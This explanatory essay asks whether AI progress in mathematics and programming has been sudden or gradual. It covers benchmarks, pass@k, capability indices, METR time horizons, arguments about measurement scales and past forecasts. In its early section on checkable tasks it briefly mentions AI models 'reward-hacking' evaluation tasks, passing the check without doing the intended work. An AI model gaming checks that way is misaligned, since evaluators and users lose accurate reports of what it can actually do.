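# Sudden and gradual gains in AI mathematics and programming

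## Formal reasoning tasks and how AI progress on them is measured

In about two years, AI systems went from failing most problems of the kind that appear in mathematical olympiads, the hardest competitions for school students, to proving famous open conjectures. Their programming improved over the same period. Many people experienced the change as a jump. The systems may have become good at mathematics and programming suddenly, or they may have improved steadily, with people noticing only once they passed a certain level. Determining which happened depends on what researchers measured and how.

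Most of these systems are large language models, programs that produce text one fragment at a time using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date.

### Formal and checkable tasks

A formal reasoning task is a mathematical or programming task whose result can be judged right or wrong by fixed rules. A checkable task is one whose answer a program can mark. Most tasks in AI testing are both. An olympiad proof in ordinary English is formal because its validity depends on the rules of logic, but it is not checkable because a person still has to read it.

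The simplest check compares the final number in a reply with the correct answer. For example, the remainder when 7<sup>100</sup> is divided by 13 is 9, and a program can mark a reply to that problem instantly. Because the program checks only the final answer, a muddled argument that ends in 9 earns full credit, as does a blind guess, which has a one in thirteen chance of being right here.

The usual way to check a program is to run it. If the task is to write a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates, a test might give it the list 3, 1, 3 and expect 1, 3 back. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of hand-written problems checked this way, with a few tests for each. Tests only sample a program's behaviour, so wrong code can pass. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added 80 times as many tests to HumanEval,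 success rates fell for almost every model, by as much as 28.9%. Good checks are still hard to write. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, revised its set of tasks in January 2026, it dropped or rewrote dozens of them. Some had faulty scoring, and others were easy to "reward-hack", which means passing the check without doing the intended work.

A proof in Lean leaves much less room for this. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Here is a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

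```
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The part before `:= by` states the theorem. The two `obtain` lines use the definition of evenness to get an *m* with *a* = *m* + *m* and an *n* with *b* = *n* + *n*. The last line gives *m* + *n* as half of *a* + *b* and leaves the arithmetic to an automatic procedure called `omega`. If `m + n` were changed to `m + n + 1`, Lean would reject the proof. People still have to check that the theorem is the one they meant. For instance, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A careless translation of a conjecture can therefore make it trivial or false.

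Automatic checks are useful for measurement because they require few resources and apply the same standard to old and new models. Developers can also turn them into rewards for training. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning, which uses such rewards, is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Progress is therefore easiest to produce on the same tasks where it is easiest to measure, so scores on these tasks are a poor guide to AI progress in general.

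### Two stages of training, and computation at answer time

In the first stage, pretraining, a model processes a huge body of text and at each position assigns a probability to every fragment that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the fragment that did come next more probable. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text after this stage. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct next fragment, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always assigned the correct fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms.

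Losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text and that text was absent from the training data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse a series of comparable losses from OpenAI, covering 13 of its models on a fixed sample from the company's own code. They call the loss log-perplexity, another name for the same average.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and the algorithm makes it more likely to repeat the kind of working that earned a reward. The reward can come from human judgements, which developers use to make models helpful and polite, or from an automatic check, as in reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The check needs only the correct number, a set of tests or a statement to prove, so nobody has to write out a solution for the model to imitate. Developers use reinforcement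 learning on checkable answers to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

Answer-time computation is the computation a model in use spends on a problem while its parameters stay fixed. The model can write out longer reasoning, or make many attempts from which a person or program picks one. The same model can therefore score quite differently on the same problems, depending on how much computation the tester allows.

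### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. The effective maximum may be below 100%, because some benchmarks have errors in their answer keys.

Scores near the bottom are just as uninformative. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that GPT-2, a model from 2019, was much more capable than its predecessor GPT, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that benchmark designers tend to select tasks because current models struggle with them. Scores on such benchmarks start near zero and can stay there for some time while models improve.

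### Counting several attempts: pass@k

When a tester allows several attempts, the usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which gives

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this quantity over its problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* shows three HumanEval problems on which a single attempt by its model, Codex, succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Put into the formula, those figures give:

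| Problem | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Medium | 17% | 84% | almost 100% |
| Hard | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Average | 36% | 63% | 80% |

One model, with no further training, scores 36% or 80% on this tiny benchmark according to the number of attempts.

Since testers do not know *p*, they collect *n* attempts per problem, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that include at least one success:

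$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If only one of 200 attempts at a problem succeeds, pass@100 is 50%, a score that depends entirely on one lucky run. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) criticizes the measure for this and proposes a stricter one, which counts a problem as solved only if at least a chosen fraction of the attempts is correct. If that fraction is one half, Codex solves one of the three problems above. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting scores for many values of *k*, because pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions.

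The usefulness of a high pass@k in practice depends on how reliably a user can identify a correct attempt. Lean checks proofs automatically, so a user can easily find the one valid proof among a hundred attempts. But if a hundred attempts at a numerical problem produce forty different answers, a user without the answer key cannot tell which to believe.

### The capability index

A capability index gets around saturation by combining many benchmarks. It is a single score per model, which researchers estimate statistically from the model's results on all of them. Ho and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group Epoch AI, assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows an S-shaped curve:

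$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

If α is 2 and capability rises by one unit a year, starting three units below the benchmark's difficulty, the yearly scores are 0.2%, 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The score rises from 0.2% to 12% in the first two years and from 12% to 88% in the next two, so steady progress can in principle look sudden to someone who follows only this benchmark.

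Ho and colleagues estimated model capabilities and benchmark difficulties and slopes by finding the set of values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale, because other models' scores link their benchmarks. The calculation uses neither release dates nor training computation, so any trend over time comes from the scores. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

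The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues fixed both by reference to one old benchmark, WinoGrande. A capability score of 2.6 means little except in comparison with other models' scores. The distances between models also depend on the assumed S-curve. Specialisation is not visible in a single score. For example, Anthropic's models scored higher than the fit predicted on a programming benchmark and lower on one that uses images.

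### The time horizon

METR's measure covers fewer kinds of task but uses a familiar unit, time. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs.

The procedure begins with a collection of automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version METR used in early 2026 had 228 tasks. Kwa and colleagues' examples range from a three-second task, identifying which of four files is a shell script, to an eight-hour one, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies thirtyfold.

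Next, METR determines how long each task takes a human. It pays skilled professionals to do the task, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no valid measurement and use an expert's estimate instead. Most of the longest tasks rely on estimates, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that it rated at eight hours or more.

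The AI model then attempts every task several times, and each run counts as a success or a failure. Longer tasks generally have lower success rates. METR fits a logistic curve to this decline:

$$p_{\text{success}}=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h-\log t)\big).$$

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *h* and β are fitted for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the term in brackets is zero and the predicted success rate is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

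For a model with a horizon *h* of 120 minutes and β equal to 1, the curve predicts success on 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The model's 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>, according to METR's (2026) note on its modelling assumptions. The fit does not use release dates. METR plots the horizons against release dates afterwards, so the trend in that plot is a finding about the models, not an assumption of the method.

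According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. The human times are for someone like a new hire who has never seen the project, and someone who knew the code would need less time. A thousand one-hour problems in a row still count as one-hour tasks. An AI's success rate also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on every task at its horizon. On tasks about as long as its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

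That last pattern is relevant to a popular interpretation of the curve, in which a model has a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates across a set of tasks cannot show that the risk is constant, because they depend both on how the risk changes during a task and on how the tasks differ from one another.

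The estimates are also rough. METR says the choice of tasks alone often makes them uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and by May 2026 it was warning that its collection could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. This was another case of saturation, since too few tasks remained that the best models failed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

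Nguyen and Fithian raise a problem that more tasks would not necessarily fix. They reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI models. A model that could do the 2-minute tasks was therefore close to doing the 30-minute ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's logarithmic plot.

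## What counts as a sudden gain

A gain is sudden when a small change in some other quantity comes with a large change in ability. Studies of AI use four such quantities: the size of the model, the number of training steps, the calendar date and the difficulty of the task. A gain can be sudden over one of them and gradual over the rest.

### Size, training, time and difficulty

Researchers study the effect of model size by training models that differ mainly in their number of parameters and comparing their scores. An ability is called emergent if smaller models score near chance and larger ones score well above it. Such a gain is sudden as model size increases, but not necessarily over time, because a developer can train the small and large models in the same month.

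Researchers study training steps by testing a single model repeatedly as it learns. An ability may appear within a short part of a long training run. Users don't see this happen because they use only the finished model.

Most people who say that AI jumped mean that it improved quickly in calendar time. The usual plot shows the best score so far against release dates, so it partly reflects when companies choose to release models. A company that holds a model back for a year will appear to improve more suddenly than one that releases a small improvement every month, even if their research advanced at the same pace.

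Suppose that, at a given moment, a model's success rate drops from nearly 100% to nearly zero over a narrow range of task difficulty. A slightly better model would then succeed reliably at a whole range of tasks that the first model nearly always failed. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) call this a crashing wave in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. In a rising tide, success declines gently with difficulty, and each improvement in the model raises it a little at every level. They had experienced workers rate AI answers to text-based work tasks, collected over 60,000 ratings, and found a rising tide. From a starting success rate of 60%, the rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that took people ten times as long. The decline is much steeper on METR's software tasks.

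The same ratings show different patterns for model size and release year. Models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones mostly on short tasks, while models from 2025 beat those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same margin at every length. Such comparisons can mislead when scores are already near the maximum. *CurveShift* (2026) finds that a single ability rising evenly reproduces most of the recent pattern in which AI agents appear to have gained most on hard tasks. Agents already passed the easy tasks, so only the hard ones had room to show improvement.

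### Level shift, slope change and surprise

Even along one axis, such as calendar time, people use "sudden" to mean different things. For example, a hypothetical index of programming ability that has long risen by 10 points a year might continue in three ways.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| Level shift | 100 | 110 | 150 | 160 | 170 | 180 |
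| Slope change | 100 | 110 | 130 | 150 | 170 | 190 |

A level shift is a one-off step up, after which the old rate may resume. Here the index gains an extra 30 points in year 3 and then goes back to 10 a year. If the developer had announced the improvement beforehand, it would surprise nobody. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate. Here the rate doubles without any single leap, and forecasters might have predicted that too, for instance from a planned increase in spending. Surprise depends on what people expected. Even if the index had stayed on its old trend, forecasters who had assumed 5 points a year would have been 25 points too low by year 6.

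*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last revised 2020), AI Impacts' survey of past technologies, and Grace's account of it, *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), describe similar cases. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it did not start a faster trend, since some forty years passed before anyone built a larger one. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, greatly increased the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic. Grace argues that an observer could have predicted this, because a missile that coasts that far has to travel at thousands of knots and rockets were visibly improving faster than aircraft. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars arrived and by 164 around the time they did, yet no record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole series.

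Level shifts and slope changes often occur together. In 14 of the 15 trends where Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress, at least one such change coincided with a jump, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Of the two, only a slope change gives reason to expect faster progress afterwards. The difference Epoch AI reports on its capability index, 14 points a year for the best reasoning models against 6 for other models, is a slope change.

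### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a jump by how early it came:

$$\text{years ahead}=\frac{\text{new value}-\text{value expected on the old trend}}{\text{old yearly rate}} .$$

In the group's example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, and now a new device reaches 800. The old trend would have given 610, so the device is 190 units above it, which is 95 years of progress at the old rate. In the table above, the level shift puts the index three years ahead in year 3, and the slope change puts it one year ahead.

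AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything beyond that large. It calls a jump robust if, in its researchers' judgement, the new point clearly departs from any plausible continuation of the trend. Across 38 trends, they found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Only 14 jumps, spread over 12 trends, were both large and robust. These came from ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the atomic bomb. On average, a trend had one large robust jump per thousand years of data. Large robust jumps made up 1.4% of new data points but 14% of total progress. Because the researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps, these frequencies are best read as upper limits.

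The measure has two weaknesses that matter for AI. First, the size of a jump in years depends on the earlier rate of progress. Until 1987, the highest temperature at which any known material conducted electricity without resistance had been rising by about 0.41 degrees a year. A new ceramic then put the record about 57 degrees above that trend, or 140 years ahead. Afterwards the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year, a rate at which 57 degrees would be ten years of progress. Second, thresholds of 10 and 100 years are nearly impossible to reach in a fast-moving field. On an index where leading models scored about 150 in 2025 and the trend is 14 points a year, a model would have to score 1,400 points above the trend to be 100 years ahead. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in computer chess or image recognition, but that does not rule out jumps of several months or a few years.

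The other weakness is that someone has to choose the curve that represents the old trend. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But warship sizes had been following a curve that steepened towards a vertical line, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. AI Impacts estimates that the atomic bomb was about 7,000 years ahead. By Grace's rounded figures, explosives improved from 0.5 to 2 times the strength of TNT over a thousand years, then reached 4,500 times in 1945. A straight line through the earlier figures would put the bomb about three million years ahead. The bomb was an enormous jump by either estimate, but whether the Great Eastern counts as a large one depends on the choice of curve.

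### How steady ability can produce a steep score

Some jumps in the historical record resulted from gradual improvement. Aircraft became faster and flew further every year from 1903, but until 1919 none could cross the Atlantic without stopping, so none could count towards the record for crossing it. Once their range was long enough, years of gains in speed showed up in the record at once, and the crossing time fell to about a quarter of the fastest liner's. AI benchmarks can have a similar threshold, for instance when a tester gives credit for a long answer only if every step is right.

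Even without a rule of that kind, steady progress can look sudden on a single benchmark, as the S-curve behind the capability index showed. How sudden it looks depends on the mix of items. Suppose a model's chance of solving each item follows that curve with α equal to 1, and its ability rises by one unit a year from −3 to 3. The model takes two tests. Every item in the first has difficulty 0, while the second has equal numbers of items at difficulties −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3.

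| Ability | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, equally hard items | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |
| Score, items spread in difficulty | 13.8% | 24.2% | 36.6% | 50% | 63.4% | 75.8% | 86.2% |

On the equally hard items, the score rises by 7 points in the first year, 15 in the second and 23 in each of the next two, then more slowly. By AI Impacts' measure, the score of 26.9% came about a year early, because continuing the previous year's gain of 7.2 points would have given 19.1%, even though ability was exactly on schedule. On the spread-out items, where only the choice of questions is different, the score rises almost in a straight line over the same six years, by 10 to 13 points a year.

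The test also affects where the steep part falls. In Epoch AI's data, one setting of GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, scored 78% on mock questions from an American school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. A somewhat better model therefore had much less room to improve on the competition questions than on FrontierMath.

### Lewis's argument that capability has no unit

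The calculation above assumed that ability can be measured in equal units. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no one has such units, and that phrases such as "a big leap" or "exponential improvement" therefore have no fixed meaning when applied to AI capability.

The argument depends on the difference between ordinal and interval scales. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. An interval scale also makes differences comparable, so going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines each type of scale by the changes one can make to its numbers without losing information. On an interval scale, one can multiply the numbers by a positive number and add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. An ordinal scale allows any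 change that preserves the order. Claims about acceleration, or about one leap being bigger than another, need at least an interval scale.

Lewis points out that getting from a test to such a claim takes two steps. The score has to reflect the trait the test measures, and that trait has to match what people care about. Loose connections are enough for ranking. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4. Concluding that the first person is 50% better would require both connections to be almost exact, and they almost never are. According to an earlier essay, *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem*, a 20-point rise on the 300 problems of FrontierMath could mean that a model has become much better at mathematics or that it has learned one trick that solves 60 similar problems, and the score alone does not show which.

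A capability index has the same problem, according to Lewis, because its units depend on the S-curve that its designers assume. On that curve, a gain from 50% to 73% on a benchmark is as large as a gain from 73% to 88%. If score rose in a straight line with ability, the first gain would be about one and a half times as large as the second. Lewis notes that a clipped straight line fits Epoch AI's data about as well as the S-curve does. He considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem because it doesn't change the broad trend. A more serious problem, in his view, is the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) traces a similar point to 1975 work on educational testing, which held that any transformation that preserves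 the order of the estimated abilities gives an equally valid model.

Time horizons are measured in minutes, but Lewis thinks that taking this unit literally leads to absurd results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. In minutes, this single version update gained 426, more than all previous AI progress combined. The update was only 1.3 doublings, compared with about six from GPT-4, which had a four-minute horizon, to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs multiplies as tasks get harder, and that a less able person takes some multiple of an abler person's time. If so, steady improvement would make horizons grow exponentially.

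Mertens and colleagues' results contain a more extreme case. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60% to 70%. The researchers also calculate that the length of task models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which compounds to a more than fortyfold increase over the same 15 months. Both figures describe the same improvement. The multiple is so large because success hardly depends on task length in their data, so a small gain in success is equivalent to a very large gain in length.

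### A test on METR's data

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data, from October 2026, makes it possible to check part of Lewis's argument. In place of METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces joined end to end, and let the data determine its shape:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta f(\log t) .$$

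Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, α is the AI model's ability, and β is a constant shared by all models. The function *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can rise quickly or slowly but cannot fall. A more elaborate version also lets each task's difficulty vary around the value given by *f*, and allows for similar tasks, and repeated attempts at a task, to have similar outcomes.

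To check that the extra flexibility was not just fitting noise, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curve on four and predicted results on the fifth. Both versions predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which lie in the nearly flat stretch of the curve between 2 and 30 minutes.

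A small improvement is enough to cross the flat stretch, but it appears on a plot of horizons as a fifteenfold leap, which can mislead anyone looking for jumps. In Nguyen and Fithian's fit, a model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed at tasks of any length than one with a 4-minute horizon. Lewis is therefore right that equal distances on METR's plot can represent unequal gains.

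The larger trend held up much better. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities themselves, the α values, which are on a log-odds scale and don't have to be converted into minutes. After they rescaled the abilities with two constants, they matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line assumption distorts the horizons in the flat stretch, but the resulting plot shows ability in log-odds well. Lewis reports that plotting the plain percentage of METR's tasks that each model completes also gives nearly the same graph.

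So progress has the same overall shape on the log-time, log-odds and raw-score scales. This is only limited evidence for that shape, because all three scales use the same tasks. If METR had happened to choose many tasks of similar difficulty, all three curves would steepen at the same place. The agreement also doesn't show whether success on these tasks tracks anything people care about more broadly.

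### Claims that survive a change of scale

If Lewis is entirely right and only the order of models is real, any claim of acceleration fails, because there is always a scale on which progress is steady. For example, a scale could score each level of ability by the date an AI model first reached it. The best models would then advance by one year every year, by definition.

Claims about order and dates do not depend on the scale used to measure progress. If forecasters expected an AI model to win a gold medal at a mathematical olympiad in 2030 and one did so in 2025, the result came five years early. Surprise is therefore the easiest kind of suddenness to establish, as long as people wrote their forecasts down and the milestone was clear. Comparisons of speed between the same two levels do not depend on the scale either. If one developer took six months to go from the level of model A to the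 level of model B, and another took twelve, the first was twice as fast, however far apart A and B are.

Even which of two models is better can be uncertain. *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* mentions two Google models from late 2025, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. One solved more of FrontierMath's easier problems, while the other solved more of its hardest.

A sharp corner in a trend is better evidence of a real change than a gradual bend, because smoothly stretching a scale can turn a straight line into a curve but cannot create a corner. The scale would need a corner of its own at exactly the right level, and Lewis thinks AI scales may have one. Both Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons start rising faster around 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but many new benchmarks that test multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time. Lewis calculates that scores on benchmarks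 released since then rise about 1.5 times as steeply with ability as scores on older ones. METR's collection also changes from very short software actions to longer tasks. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since the newer benchmarks could be steeper even if the index measures ability correctly.

If the corner comes from the scale, it should appear at a fixed level, so a developer that reaches that level a year late should speed up a year late. If progress itself sped up, developers at different levels should speed up at the same time. In practice, developers that lag behind also adopt new training methods late, which makes the two explanations harder to tell apart.

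### The best reply to Lewis

The strongest reply is that Lewis sets a standard that most measurement can't meet. A reader commenting on Lewis's essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, observes that even temperature involves a convention. Someone could argue that going from 10 to 100 kelvin is the same size of change as going from 100 to 1,000. Scientists settled on one scale because it was useful, though others were possible. By that standard, a claim of a jump only has to hold on the few scales that people have good reasons to use, such as raw scores on a test with well-spread difficulties, log-odds of success, and the logarithm of human time. The atomic bomb would pass a test like that, but the increase from 2 to 30 minutes on METR's tasks would not.

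Lewis accepts that some scales are plainly worse than others and that people can often tell which of two gaps is larger, but he thinks measuring rates usefully requires much more. He seems to be right about "AI capability" in general, because nobody has said what quantity that is.

Lewis's objection has less force against narrower claims. "The odds that this model solves a problem from this set have doubled" is true or false whether or not capability has a unit. Lewis would answer that this measures success on the set of problems, not mathematical ability. He accepts that success and ability are nearly the same in games, since being good at chess is very close to winning at chess. This is sometimes true of formal reasoning tasks too. Mathematicians want a correct proof of an open conjecture for its own sake, not just as a sign of some other ability, and the date of the proof does not depend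 on any scale. There is still no agreed unit for how much harder one conjecture is than another, so a list of solved problems can show that AI passed a milestone early without showing how much it improved.

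## What forecasters expected and what happened

Written forecasts can show how surprising a result was, even without a scale for measuring AI capability. Forecasts about AI mathematics and programming go back to at least 2016. Most of those whose dates have passed were too low, but some were accurate and a few were much too high.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and various colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) lists one group's 2016 estimates of how long AI would need for an even chance of reaching certain milestones. The median estimate was 35 years for performing well in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, and 50 years for proving theorems. Only 18 people answered the Putnam question, with estimates ranging from 5 to 1,000 years, and only 16 answered the one about theorems.

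*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey had later predicted dates in the newer surveys. The combined forecast of the 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The six exceptions included both tasks from research mathematics: routinely coming up with and proving theorems fit for top journals, and solving a long-standing open problem without further human input. The second task could be met by solving one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Within three years, AI systems were solving long-standing problems with varying amounts of human help.

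The wording of the questions had a large effect. Half of the respondents named a date for a given probability, and the other half gave a probability for a given date. The first half put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, and the second half put it 34 years away. That gap is larger than the 14-year change in the overall forecast between 2016 and 2023, from 2061 to 2047. The surveys show that researchers as a group did not expect AI to be doing research mathematics by 2026, but not how many years off they were.

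### The contest on the MATH benchmark

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had released the MATH benchmark of competition problems, set up a contest to predict the best score on it in each of the next four Junes. The best score at the time was 6.9%. Professional forecasters competed for prize money. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that their combined forecast for 30 June 2022 was 12.7%, and that they did not expect a score above 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had been surprised by how high their 2025 forecast was. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in a paper published on 30 June 2022.

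The forecasters had assigned probabilities to the whole range of possible scores, and 50.3% was far into the upper tail. The contest's website limited how spread out a forecast could be, which explains part of the error. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought it 90% likely that the result would have exceeded his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety to predict the best score in 2026, with no restriction on the shape of the forecast. The group gave only about a one in four chance that it would be above 50.3% by then.

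In the same contest, forecasters overestimated how well models would recognise images altered to fool them. The MATH result also depended heavily on the deadline. If Google had published a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

Forecasts for the next year were much better. Steinhardt made his in July 2022, when he already knew about Minerva. According to his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the best score in June 2023 was 69.6%, which fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so his median forecast was slightly too high.

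### Odds on an olympiad gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems, and contestants usually need to solve four or five for a gold medal. In early 2022 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published their odds that an AI would win gold at one of the next four olympiads. The two researchers had long disagreed about how smoothly AI would progress, with Christiano expecting smoother progress. In Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), his probability is less than 8% and Yudkowsky's is more than 16%. Christiano gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years. He thought a silver or bronze medal much more likely, at perhaps 20%.

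AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, the last olympiad that counted, but none of them solved the hardest problem. Christiano had said in advance how much credit Yudkowsky should get for a gold medal. The usual way to compare two forecasters is to take the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened, and its logarithm to base 2 gives the winner's advantage in bits:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08}=1,\qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84}\approx 0.13 .$$

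The first figure is Yudkowsky's advantage if an AI won gold, and the second is Christiano's if none did. One bit means that someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky's forecasts twice as much weight. Christiano added that even this might be too much, since neither of them had thought very carefully about the question. Yudkowsky's lower bound of 16% also allowed an 84% chance of no gold medal, so the result is at best a mild success for his view.

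Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same question of 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave gold by 2025 a probability of 2.3%, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on MATH and two language benchmarks. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

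The same forecasters were too hopeful about green technology. They expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Their low forecasts for AI therefore did not come from general doubt about new technology.

### Forecasts about research mathematics

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in late 2024, it also interviewed four mathematicians about the future of their field. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, said AI was very unlikely to do mathematical research unassisted within three to four years. He thought people would first need a lot of experience working alongside AI. Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, guessed that AI would overtake human researchers in about ten years.

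Tao's three years have not yet passed, but the forecast already looks doubtful. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of its work on the Riemann hypothesis. According to that account, a staff member who was not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt a proof and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR warns that a simple prompt can hide the human expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the result. Tao could still be right if "unassisted" is read strictly enough to exclude that kind of help.

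The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts that its expert panel made in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

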